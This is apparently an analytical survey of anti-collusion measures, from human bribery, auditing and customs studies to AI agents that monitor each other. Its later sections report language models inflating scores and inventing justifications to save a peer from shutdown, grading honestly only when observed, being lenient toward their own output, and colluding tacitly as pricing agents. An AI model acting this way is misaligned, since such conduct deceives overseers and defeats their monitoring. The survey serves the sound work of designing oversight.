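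Abbink ran his bribery experiment with students at the University of Bonn in March 1999. Each student played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds and earned talers, an invented currency that was converted into cash at the end. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

In each round, the firm could offer the official 1 to 9 talers. It paid a fee of 2 talers to make an offer, even if the official refused. If the official accepted, the firm paid the bribe and the official received three times the amount. There was then a 0.3% chance that the computer would disqualify both players, in which case they lost everything they had earned. If they were not disqualified, the official chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm. Favouring the firm gave it 20 extra talers and cost the official 6. It also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other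 people in the session, a total of 48, which was more than the pair could gain together.

| | Official decides honestly | Official favours the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **No bribe** | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| **Official accepts a bribe of 6** | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

An official who cares only about money will keep the bribe and still decide honestly, because the favour costs 6 talers and the firm has already paid. A firm that foresees this offers nothing. The students knew which round was the last, so the same reasoning applies to that round and then to each earlier one, which rules out bribery between fixed partners as well.

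Abbink divided 54 students into nine independent groups, each with three students playing firms and three playing officials, and re-matched them at random within their group every round. He did not tell them how small the groups were. For comparison, he used 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment he ran with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner. He did not randomly assign students to the two conditions, but both used the same software, and the instructions differed only in how they described the matching.

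Firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round in fixed pairs and 1.65 with changing partners, a drop of 43.7%. Officials favoured the firm in 43.3% of rounds in fixed pairs and 14.3% with changing partners, a drop of two thirds. Because the favours were so harmful to everyone else, changing partners raised the average payoff per round from 29.59 to 32.22 talers.

Firms and officials both behaved differently when their partners changed. Firms offered nothing in about two thirds of rounds, and officials who did receive an offer were less likely to return the favour. Abbink saw the same tendency among officials when he looked at large and small offers separately, which suggests they weren't simply responding to smaller bribes, although this evidence is weaker.

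Still, bribery did not disappear. Officials gave up 6 talers to reward someone they could not identify or arrange to meet again. The firms also had reason to offer bribes. An accepted bribe of 5 talers costs the firm 7 with the fee, and the small risk of losing a whole session's earnings adds about 3. The favour is worth 20, so an accepted bribe pays if the official grants the favour about half the time. Roughly four offers in ten led to a favourable decision, and a refused offer cost only the fee, so bribing a stranger came close to paying for itself.

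Random matching removes the expectation of future bribes, but an official may still feel obliged to return a favour already received. In the small game described earlier, a monitor that has never met the worker has received no favour from it to return. Returned favours are a greater risk in arrangements like Cahyono's, where two agents check each other in the same round.

Firms also carried their experience from one official to the next, offering larger bribes after a favourable decision than after an honest one. The difference was 3.43 talers in fixed pairs and 1.20 talers with changing partners, even though the next official was then usually someone else. Abbink takes this as a sign that firms were learning what to expect from officials in general.

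Abbink had reasons to expect a weaker result. Earlier researchers had compared fixed and changing groups in public goods games, where each member decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Some found that fixed groups paid in more, one found no significant difference, and one found that changing groups paid in more. In his earlier experiment with Irlenbusch and Renner, the harm to other participants had almost no effect on bribery. The 0.3% risk of disqualification reduced bribery significantly, although even a pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds had only an 8.6% chance of being caught.

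### Who changes, the briber or the official?

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) compared the effect of rotation in the two countries. In both, officials with changing partners more often kept the bribe without returning the favour. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Rotation had no significant effect on Chinese firms' offers.

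Bühren's explanation involves *guanxi*, the strong ties of reciprocity and trust in Chinese economic life, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review from the anti-corruption research centre U4. On this account, Chinese firms expected even an unfamiliar official to return a favour. The officials in the experiment often did not return it.

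Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. In Abbink's game, bribing a stranger is risky because the official can keep the money and do nothing in return, but these officials did not have that option. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted a smaller share of the bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. The researchers explain the wasted offers with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more money.

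In all three experiments, officials made fewer corrupt decisions under rotation. Bribers also bribed less in both German studies, but not among Bühren's Chinese participants or in the experiment by Fisar and colleagues. The officials matter more to an overseer because they decide whether the harm happens. But an operator who counts attempted deals in the agents' messages could wrongly conclude that rotation has failed.

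A common alternative to rotation is the "four eyes principle", under which two people must decide together. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups in China and Germany acted more corruptly than individuals deciding alone, both when paying bribes and when taking them. This is a warning against letting monitors confer, but not against cross-checking, where they report separately.

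### Bad news before the successor arrives

In the bribery experiments, rotation works by separating two people who might trade favours, but it can also work by bringing in someone who has no reason to hide old mistakes. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied this second effect in the small and medium business division of a multinational bank in Argentina, where 100 loan officers dealt with 1,248 firms.

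Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month. These two tasks conflict, because a poor rating suggests that the officer should not have recommended the loan. It also shows that the officer is good at spotting trouble, but if it would hurt the officer's reputation more than help it, the officer will keep quiet and hope that the firm recovers. A successor, who didn't recommend the loan, can report its problems without embarrassment. An officer who expects to be replaced therefore does better to report the bad news first and at least get credit for noticing it.

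The bank recommended giving each firm a new officer after three years. Once an officer and a firm had worked together for 34 months, their relationship had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Hertzberg and colleagues tested how well the officers' ratings predicted default, controlling for the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. This kept them from mistaking changes in a firm's financial health for changes in an officer's honesty.

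At the end of the first year of a relationship, firms with a rating of 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms with the best rating, 1. A year later, the difference had disappeared. By the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over soon, the difference had risen to 28 points.

The same pattern appeared even when the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment records did not show the pattern, which makes it unlikely that the firms had become easier to judge.

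The officers' careers help explain their behaviour. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. When a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the earlier officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors' own careers did not suffer from bad news they reported within six months of taking over. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their reporting as rotation approached.

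Officers on a predictable schedule therefore seem to have rated firms honestly mainly when a handover was close. In the second year, when a successor was still far off, their ratings added almost nothing to what other banks already knew. An unpredictable handover date might make officers more consistently honest, but Hertzberg and colleagues could not test this because the same three-year rule applied to everyone. They also could not work out how often to rotate officers, because they did not measure the drawbacks of rotation. They suggest that officers learn things about borrowers that are hard to pass on, and that an officer who will soon lose a firm has less reason to learn them.

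Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examine this drawback with data on individual loans. If a loan goes bad shortly after a handover, a bank with hard information (facts it can verify) can tell whether the old loan officer or the new one was at fault. If the bank has to rely on soft information, such as an impression of the borrower's character, each officer can blame the other, and both have less reason to make an effort. AI agents that take over half-finished work from each other could create the same problem. An operator can reduce it by saving a copy of the work at each handover, but can't tell from the copy whether the first agent's plan was sensible.

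### Auditors whom the plants no longer choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The rules already required some rotation by barring an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency could win a firm work from other plants.

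Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, checked auditors' reports by sending independent engineers to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a few weeks. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Some auditors had probably taken no measurements, since plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to do one.

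Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. A lottery put about half of them under new rules, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants reported paying under the old system.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
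- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since many of those plants were still above it.

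Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The auditors' honesty therefore depended heavily on how the regulator organised their work. But some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

The results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because the four changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the trial got the bonus at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor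 who is assigned at random but paid too little will still skip the measurements, and an auditor who depends on the plant for future work has a reason to please it even if someone repeats the readings.

The repeated readings resemble the planted tests in Rahman's theory, which Duflo and colleagues cite. Pollution varies on its own, so an auditor who hasn't measured it can't guess what the engineers will find. The closest equivalent for AI monitors is Gao and colleagues' suggestion to run a trusted evaluation on some of the work. This costs more per case than planting faults, but there are no artificial faults for a monitor to recognise.

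### Customs officers and the lottery itself

Customs services use both regular transfers and random assignment. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, the rules required a computer to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, adjusting for how quickly each inspector worked. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) looked for inspectors who were paired with particular brokers, who handle importers' paperwork, more often than this random assignment would produce.

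Chalendard and colleagues found that 10% of all declarations went to inspectors whose assignment broke the rules. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The researchers did not observe bribes but conclude that brokers were paying customs staff to get the inspector they wanted. They estimate that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses.

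The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because tampering with the lottery brought them the most valuable shipments. Judging inspectors by the tax they collected would therefore have missed the corruption. Likewise, an operator who judges an AI monitor by the number of faults it reports should ask how it came to check that work.

The customs service then handed the lottery to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. After a few months, customs staff found a way to keep some declarations out of the lottery, and over the period of the reform they withheld 7.2% of the total. The withheld declarations tended to go to inspectors who had worked unusually often with the same brokers before the reform. The draw remained fair, so an audit of the random numbers would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the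 problem by comparing all the declarations that brokers had registered with those that reached the outside organisation. An operator can likewise compare the number of pieces of work the agents submitted with the number that went into the draw.

There is much less evidence on moving customs officers between offices. U4 reports that Moldova's customs service transferred 168 people in the second half of 2002. After 80% of the staff at the Cahul office had changed, the office collected more in one week than in the previous month. This figure comes from the customs service itself, and a surprise transfer may frighten people into good behaviour for a while. In Kenya, 70% of 107 customs workers agreed that rotation had increased revenue, though this measures only their opinion.

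Elsewhere, rotation achieved little. Corrupt networks in Serbia in the 1990s quickly adapted to new border crossings. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation failed to clean up one customs division, which had copied its bribery practices from others. Using data from Chinese provinces between 1998 and 2013, *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* found that the proportion of rotated officials made little difference to how vigorously a province enforced the rules against corruption. Enforcement depended much more on national campaigns.

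Rotation can also create opportunities for corruption. A secretary in the Mexican customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. Officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes, partly to recover the expense. U4 also describes a model by Bayar in which rotation makes it too expensive for each client to get to know every new official, so an intermediary does it for many clients and charges a commission. Corruption can then increase, unless officials move too often for the intermediary to keep up. Among AI agents, a coordinating agent that stays in place while the others rotate could become such an intermediary.

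The drawbacks of moving staff are easier to establish. Customs services have to pay for relocation and training, and officers lose their familiarity with local traders and routines. In El Salvador, poor planning left some transferred staff without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. People moved against their will are also less satisfied and more likely to resign. Random assignment within one office, as in Toamasina, avoids most of these problems.

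### Paying people to report their colleagues

Breaking up partnerships helps only if the new partner is willing to report what it sees. In the small game, a larger reward for reporting always makes reporting more attractive. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) tested this prediction with 2,040 employees in 151 Afghan schools, where unannounced visits had found about 18% of staff absent.

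He asked the employees by telephone, in confidence, which of their colleagues had been absent. A lottery decided whether an employee would earn money for each absent colleague reported. It also decided what the employee heard about the consequences. Some learned that the Ministry of Education might receive their reports, along with examples of the possible penalties. Others received a guarantee that only researchers would see the reports. The share of employees who reported a recent absence was as follows:

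| | No payment | Payment for each report |
|---|---|---|
| **Colleague might face a penalty** | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| **Ministry will not see the report** | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Payment nearly doubled reporting when a report could do no harm, but cut reporting by about a third when a report could do harm. The amount was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Fiorin's explanation is that many employees wanted to reduce absence but thought it wrong to take money for getting a colleague into trouble. In a later survey, 58% approved of unpaid reporting, while 69% had reservations about paid reporting. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paying for reports.

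Even in the most favourable condition, about 85% of employees reported nobody. Some may not have seen an absence, but others were afraid to report one. Three quarters of the participants thought they might face problems if they reported a colleague, and those who thought so were about 8 percentage points less likely to report. A promise of confidentiality helps little when only a few people could have noticed the absence, because the absentee can guess who reported it. The reports Fiorin received were informative, since employees who had been missing during an unannounced visit were three times as likely to be reported. Payment did not make the reports less accurate.

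A reporting channel can increase misconduct if reports have no consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which almost nobody used such a channel and misconduct was more common than without one. When punishment was severe and certain, people reported misconduct and it fell substantially. The researchers suspect that the formal channel weakened people's own motivation to follow the rules.

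### What could carry over to AI agents

Of these measures, taking the choice of monitor away from the worker probably carries over best to AI agents. It doesn't depend on shame or loyalty, since the Gujarat auditors reported differently from plant to plant depending on who appointed them, who paid them and whether anyone would repeat the readings. In OpenAI's coding workflow, as in the old Gujarat system, the worker requests its own reviews. The worker doesn't pay the reviewers, but if training rewards them for finished changes, they still have a reason to approve.

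Not meeting the same partner again should also protect against collusion among AI agents that remember their partners and respond to rewards. In Bonn, some bribery persisted because strangers reciprocated, and it is less clear what would take the place of that reciprocity among agents. A language model has learned from much human writing about returning favours, and may imitate that behaviour even when it has nothing to gain. Copies of one model may also have better reason than Bühren's Chinese firms to expect a stranger to cooperate, since the stranger is likely to act as they would.

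The loan officers' honesty depended on careers that lasted for years. An agent that starts fresh with each task has no career to protect, so knowing that a successor will take over gives it no reason to admit its errors. An operator could try to create a reason by keeping a record of each model's errors and using it to decide which model gets more work or needs retraining. This would work only if the record followed the model through changes of name and version and the model's behaviour responded to it. Rotation can still help expose faults without careers, because a new agent has no earlier rating to defend and can report an old fault freely, provided it doesn't share the blind spot that let the fault through.

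Handing over work should be easier for AI agents than for loan officers, because agents don't have to move house and a successor can read everything its predecessor wrote down. Reading still takes time, though, and the successor won't learn what its predecessor noticed but didn't record.

Fiorin's result is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. The employees in his study refused money, whereas a reward in training changes a model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model would approve of it. A model might still have absorbed the human reluctance to inform on colleagues, and that reluctance could be strongest when a report has serious consequences for the other agent. An operator can test for this reluctance with Fiorin's design by giving monitors the same faulty work and varying only what they are told will happen to the worker.

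## Experiments with language models that judge or watch each other

Researchers can test whether a monitor shields its colleagues by telling it that a bad report will hurt them and seeing whether the report changes. Potter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, looking for peer-preservation, a model's tendency to protect another AI system from shutdown against its instructions. They tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7.

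### Scoring a peer that faces shutdown

In the task most like mutual monitoring, one model (the critic) scores 20 answers by another model (its peer). A fictional company will shut the peer down if its score is below a threshold, and the researchers chose answers poor enough that an honest score leads to the shutdown. In a variant, the critic summarises a year of financial results and grades them from A to C. The results show steady losses that deserve a C, which triggers the shutdown.

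The critic was not asked to protect its peer, but it had a record of their past work together, either in a company file (sometimes with a reminder in its instructions) or as a summary in its memory. The record included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed relationship and 2.1 for an uncooperative peer.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, sometimes by strategically inflating their scores. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. The published rates of inflated scores are measured above a baseline, so they should not simply reflect careless marking.

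The study's most quoted figure, a rate of up to 99%, covers every kind of misconduct it measured. The cases Kahn describes in which misconduct was nearly certain involved Gemini 3 Flash interfering with the shutdown itself, so the figure does not estimate how often a monitor will inflate a score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead, and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Refusing is still a failure to follow instructions, but an overseer can respond by sending the work to another monitor or a person. An inflated score, by contrast, appears in the log as an ordinary pass. Some critics also scored accurately when they believed people were watching and inflated scores otherwise. Planted tests would miss such a monitor if it could tell them from ordinary work.

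A replication with five of the eight models found the same tendency, and again it was usually stronger towards cooperative peers. The effect sizes were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had updated the model.

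The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AIs. A general reluctance to seriously harm a colleague would better explain this, though neither study identifies the cause.

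### Did the staging produce the behaviour?

Staged scenarios can prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier demonstrations of models scheming to save themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without that language, the scheming almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

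Her reply answers that objection, but the scenario is staged in ways that go beyond the prompts. The critic finds a file about a trusted partner, then reads that the score it gives will decide whether the partner is shut down. The situation is familiar from fiction, and the researchers list role-playing as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data and an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training. In the replication, smaller Qwen3.5 models tended to show more of the behaviour than larger ones. A settled preference for saving colleagues would not obviously predict that difference.

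For an operator, the cause matters less than whether ordinary reviews contain the same cues. Most code reviews don't, because a monitor that finds a missing access check normally has no reason to think that reporting it will end the worker's existence. The risk is greater when reviews decide which model stays in service. In that case, the operator can remove the cue by not telling the monitor what a low score will lead to. The operator can also have someone who does not do the scoring decide what happens to the worker.

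### What rotation could still do

The critic's instructions offered nothing in return for giving a good score, so its leniency was not an exchange of favours. Rotation delays return favours or makes them less likely, so it does not reduce leniency that doesn't depend on them. All the models protected even uncooperative peers to some degree, so part of the leniency remains when random pairing replaces a trusted partner with an unfamiliar one.

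Rotation could reduce the score inflation that comes from past cooperation. As a hypothetical example, if a monitor inflated a failing score 60% of the time for a trusted partner and 40% of the time for a peer with a mixed record, breaking up trusted pairs would remove a third of the inflated scores. The rest would need a different remedy, such as retraining the monitor or hiding the consequences of its scores from it.

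Even this gain depends on what the monitor can read. The critics had only read about the cooperation, not taken part in it, and a new monitor can read about a worker's good record as easily as an old one can. An operator that rotates monitors should therefore keep trust scores and collaboration histories out of the review. It should also choose monitors from outside the worker's project, because agents can build a good history by working together as well as by checking each other.

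Random pairing doesn't prevent agents from building up a history with each other, either. In a group of eleven, any two agents meet about five times in 50 rounds. The experiment supplied ready-made trust scores, so it is unclear whether five good encounters are enough to make a monitor lenient. Wiping the monitors' memories between checks would prevent them from building up this history.

A monitor can also judge work more leniently because the work appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared how models judge the same action when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own output and when a user presents it in a new conversation. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, monitors failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often in the first case. Merely telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action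 did not have this effect.

Teams of copies should be able to remove this bias by having another copy review each change in a fresh conversation, instead of having the copy that wrote the change review it at the end of the same conversation. This will not help with faults that both copies are prone to miss. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples instead of on the monitors' own actions, which makes the monitors look more reliable than they will be in use.

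### Pricing agents and the fear of retaliation

In most experiments on tacit collusion between language models, the agents sell things instead of checking each other's work. Their incentives are similar to those in the small game. Each seller gains now by undercutting the other, as a monitor gains by reporting, but may lose more later if the other retaliates.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) describes the study he set out to reproduce, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level. The researchers then reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent charged more than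 it had in the original run, which suggests that concern about retaliation helped keep prices up.

High prices alone do not establish collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how the sellers would react if one of them undercut the others, which observed prices can't show. A seller may charge too much simply because it hasn't found the best price. The experiments on oversight mostly measure outcomes, so they are better evidence about which interventions lower prices than about which ones break up collusion.

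Garra measures the outcome with an index:

Δ = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The competitive price (1.47 in this market) is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone. The monopoly price (1.93) maximises their joint profit. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

### Warnings, fines and enforced rules

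Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 agents reached an index of 0.57 when their instructions stressed profitability. A warning that the market was under observation lowered it to 0.24, though six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. He then replaced the warning with a penalty, deducted from profits, that grew with the size and persistence of the overcharge, and the index fell to 0.08. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, so they seem to have responded to the payoff itself.

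A warning had less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). This position paper reports 20 runs per condition with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and calculates the index from profits instead of prices. Agents instructed to maximise profit reached 0.44. Telling them someone would monitor their behaviour lowered this to 0.28, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Telling them someone would monitor their thoughts made no difference.

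With this small model, forbidding collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered the sellers' profits, so the instruction seems to have made the sellers worse at pricing without making them more competitive. The same prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so an operator should be cautious about generalising from the smaller model.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that carried consequences. Two agents acted as sellers and chose how much of two products to produce, while the market set the prices. The sellers could collude without communicating if each took over a different product. The agents faced no rules in one condition, read a ban on collusion in another, and were subject to rules enforced by a program in the third.

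The program, which contains no language model, checks each round's public results for signs that the sellers have divided the market. It starts with a warning, then imposes fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort suspends the seller. Sellers can also earn back their good standing. In 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

| Experiment and measure | No oversight | Warning or written ban | Penalties |
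|---|---|---|---|
| Garra: price index | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*: profit index | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

Penalties worked much better than words in two of the three experiments. In the third, from the position paper, fines hardly helped. A "Warden", the same language model with instructions to police the market, imposed them.

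The size of the fines may explain much of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ gain from collusion,

where p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty in the period considered and S is the expected loss when it does. In the position paper, agents without oversight earned 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The extra 5.1 was about 18% of their profit, while the Warden's fines usually came to a few percent. Sellers could pay them and still come out ahead.

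Who sets the fines may also matter. A fixed program applies the same threshold every time, while a copy of the sellers' model may be lenient or bad at recognising collusion. The experiments differ in too many other ways to separate these explanations. An operator can avoid the problem by using monitors to find the evidence and a fixed rule to decide the penalty.

In the study with the strongest result, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues grade collusion by how concentrated and specialised the market is, and their program fines sellers based on much the same measures. Agents could therefore have learned to avoid those signals without becoming fully competitive. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

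### No single form of oversight worked for every model

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had two agents compete on price while a regulator either logged their decisions, asked them once to revise a price, or vetoed the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark. Asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices past it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the benchmark under all three kinds of oversight.

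The agents' notes help explain why. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's limit as a maximum and priced just below it, much as the auditors in Gujarat reported most plants as just below the pollution limit. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the limit as a target to exceed, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the competitive price as its own discovery about the market. Neither the private notes nor the public justifications reliably revealed what an agent was doing, so collusion is hard to detect from the text alone.

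The same unevenness appears when agents actually check each other's work. Once agents had fallen into approving unchecked work, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the complete log. If the average payoffs in his experiment matched those Luo and colleagues measured, accepting now earned about −1.3 points and rejecting still earned 1.3. Yet both agents kept accepting in 66% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 98% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

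An audit message that named the violation cut the figure to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 86% for Gemini and 82% for DeepSeek. Cahyono followed the pairs for only four rounds after introducing the penalty, so the agents might have adapted later. Even so, an operator can't count on a penalty working quickly, especially if the agents get no explanation.

These differences complicate the advice to mix models. A mixed pool of monitors is less likely to share errors, but a warning that restrains one model may have no effect on another, so the operator has to test each form of oversight on every model in the pool.

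These results may not fully carry over to real markets, let alone to code review. Laboratory markets leave out uncertain demand, regulators and reputations, and instructions to maximise profit in a small closed game may encourage collusion. The position paper argues that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, so laboratory results could understate the danger. This argument is reasonable for markets but less persuasive for monitors, which may not be instructed to maximise anything comparable to profit.

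### Changing the partners

No published experiment seems to have compared fixed pairs, fixed rotation and random pairing among language models that check each other's work. The closest are a few studies that change the number or type of agents, or replace a partner.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that increasing the number of AI sellers in a pricing game from two to five prevented coordination for as long as the experiment lasted. Prices also fell substantially when one agent couldn't see its competitor's past prices. Both results fit the theory that collusion is harder in larger groups and when agents know less about each other.

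Garra obtained his lowest prices by adding a third seller that set its price at random around the old competitive level. The index fell to −0.37, and every run ended below the competitive price for the three-seller market. Like an always-honest monitor, the third seller behaves the same way whatever the others do. But it also takes customers from them, so ordinary competition may account for part of the drop.

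Mixing models has been less useful against collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a larger model paired with a smaller one raised prices about as much as two models of equal size. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that sellers running on models from different companies divided the market about as much as sellers running on the same model. Different models may still catch different faults, but these results give little reason to expect that mixing them makes tacit collusion harder.

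*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) comes closest to comparing fixed and changing partners. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other earns 0. Cooperation here corresponds to monitors staying silent about each other. In an earlier experiment with people, the cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

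Most of the five small open models did not respond this way. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Taken at face value, these results count against rotation, because a model that cooperates with any partner won't stop when the partner changes.

But the design is too weak to support that conclusion. In the "shuffled" condition, a model was told that its opponent would change and then played against an agent without memory. It was also told to act as a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy. The models had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model that always picks the same option may not be reasoning about partners at all. The experiment is worth repeating with current models and a stronger design.

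In theory, agents that don't meet the same partner repeatedly can still sustain an agreement to stay silent, in a group of any size, if they share knowledge of who has reported whom. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, found reputation significantly less effective than repeated play. If the same holds among monitors, a leaked list of reporters may do less damage in practice than it could in theory, though this doesn't justify publishing the list.

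### What a replaced partner leaves behind

Cahyono's experiment offers the most direct evidence on new partners, though it tested one replacement rather than a rotation. Each new partner was an agent whose memory he had wiped. As described earlier, these agents kept to the rule when the reward was stopped. In two of the three models, the remaining agent also accepted unchecked work less often than when paired with its old partner.

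The picture changed when the reward continued. The newcomer always began by rejecting, so no pair colluded in the first round after the replacement. But it soon learned from the reward to accept, and its partner was already doing so. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding again once both agents had accepted in two rounds:

| Model | Colluding again within five rounds: one agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
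|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Even when the newcomer came from another company, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. DeepSeek newcomers brought it back especially quickly, probably because DeepSeek agents learn to accept so fast on their own.

The effect of rotation depends mainly on whether each new monitor starts without habits learned from earlier partners. If agents keep their memories, rotation soon pairs two agents that have each learned to accept unchecked work. Cahyono did not test such a pairing, but his results allow a rough guess. With the reward stopped, the remaining agents accepted in 73% of their verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If two agents of the same model acted independently at these rates, both would accept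 53%, 98% and 31% of the time, respectively. The true figures could be higher, since the agents in the experiment were facing a partner that always rejected.

But if every monitor starts without memories, it behaves like a newcomer in its first round and rejects. This protection comes from wiping the memory, so it would also work in a fixed pair. Partial wipes are much less dependable. When Cahyono removed only the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons given for each reward, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing memory. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding completely when it lost its past messages.

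The most effective change was telling the agents that complete logs could now get through, so they could finally follow the rule. Cahyono did this without changing the agents' partners or memories, and gave them faulty work to check. Agents that had been approving unchecked work read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. An operator that finds its monitors approving work without checking it should first ask whether they have any practical way to check it.

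## Tests of whether collusion can be detected from outside

Suppose eleven agents check each other's code for a week under random pairing, and the log shows 1,000 approvals and no reported faults. The log would look the same whether the work was sound or every monitor stayed silent about faults. Drawing new pairs doesn't reveal which happened, because each new monitor only adds another approval. Even perfectly random pairing therefore needs a check from outside the group.

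### Safe tests

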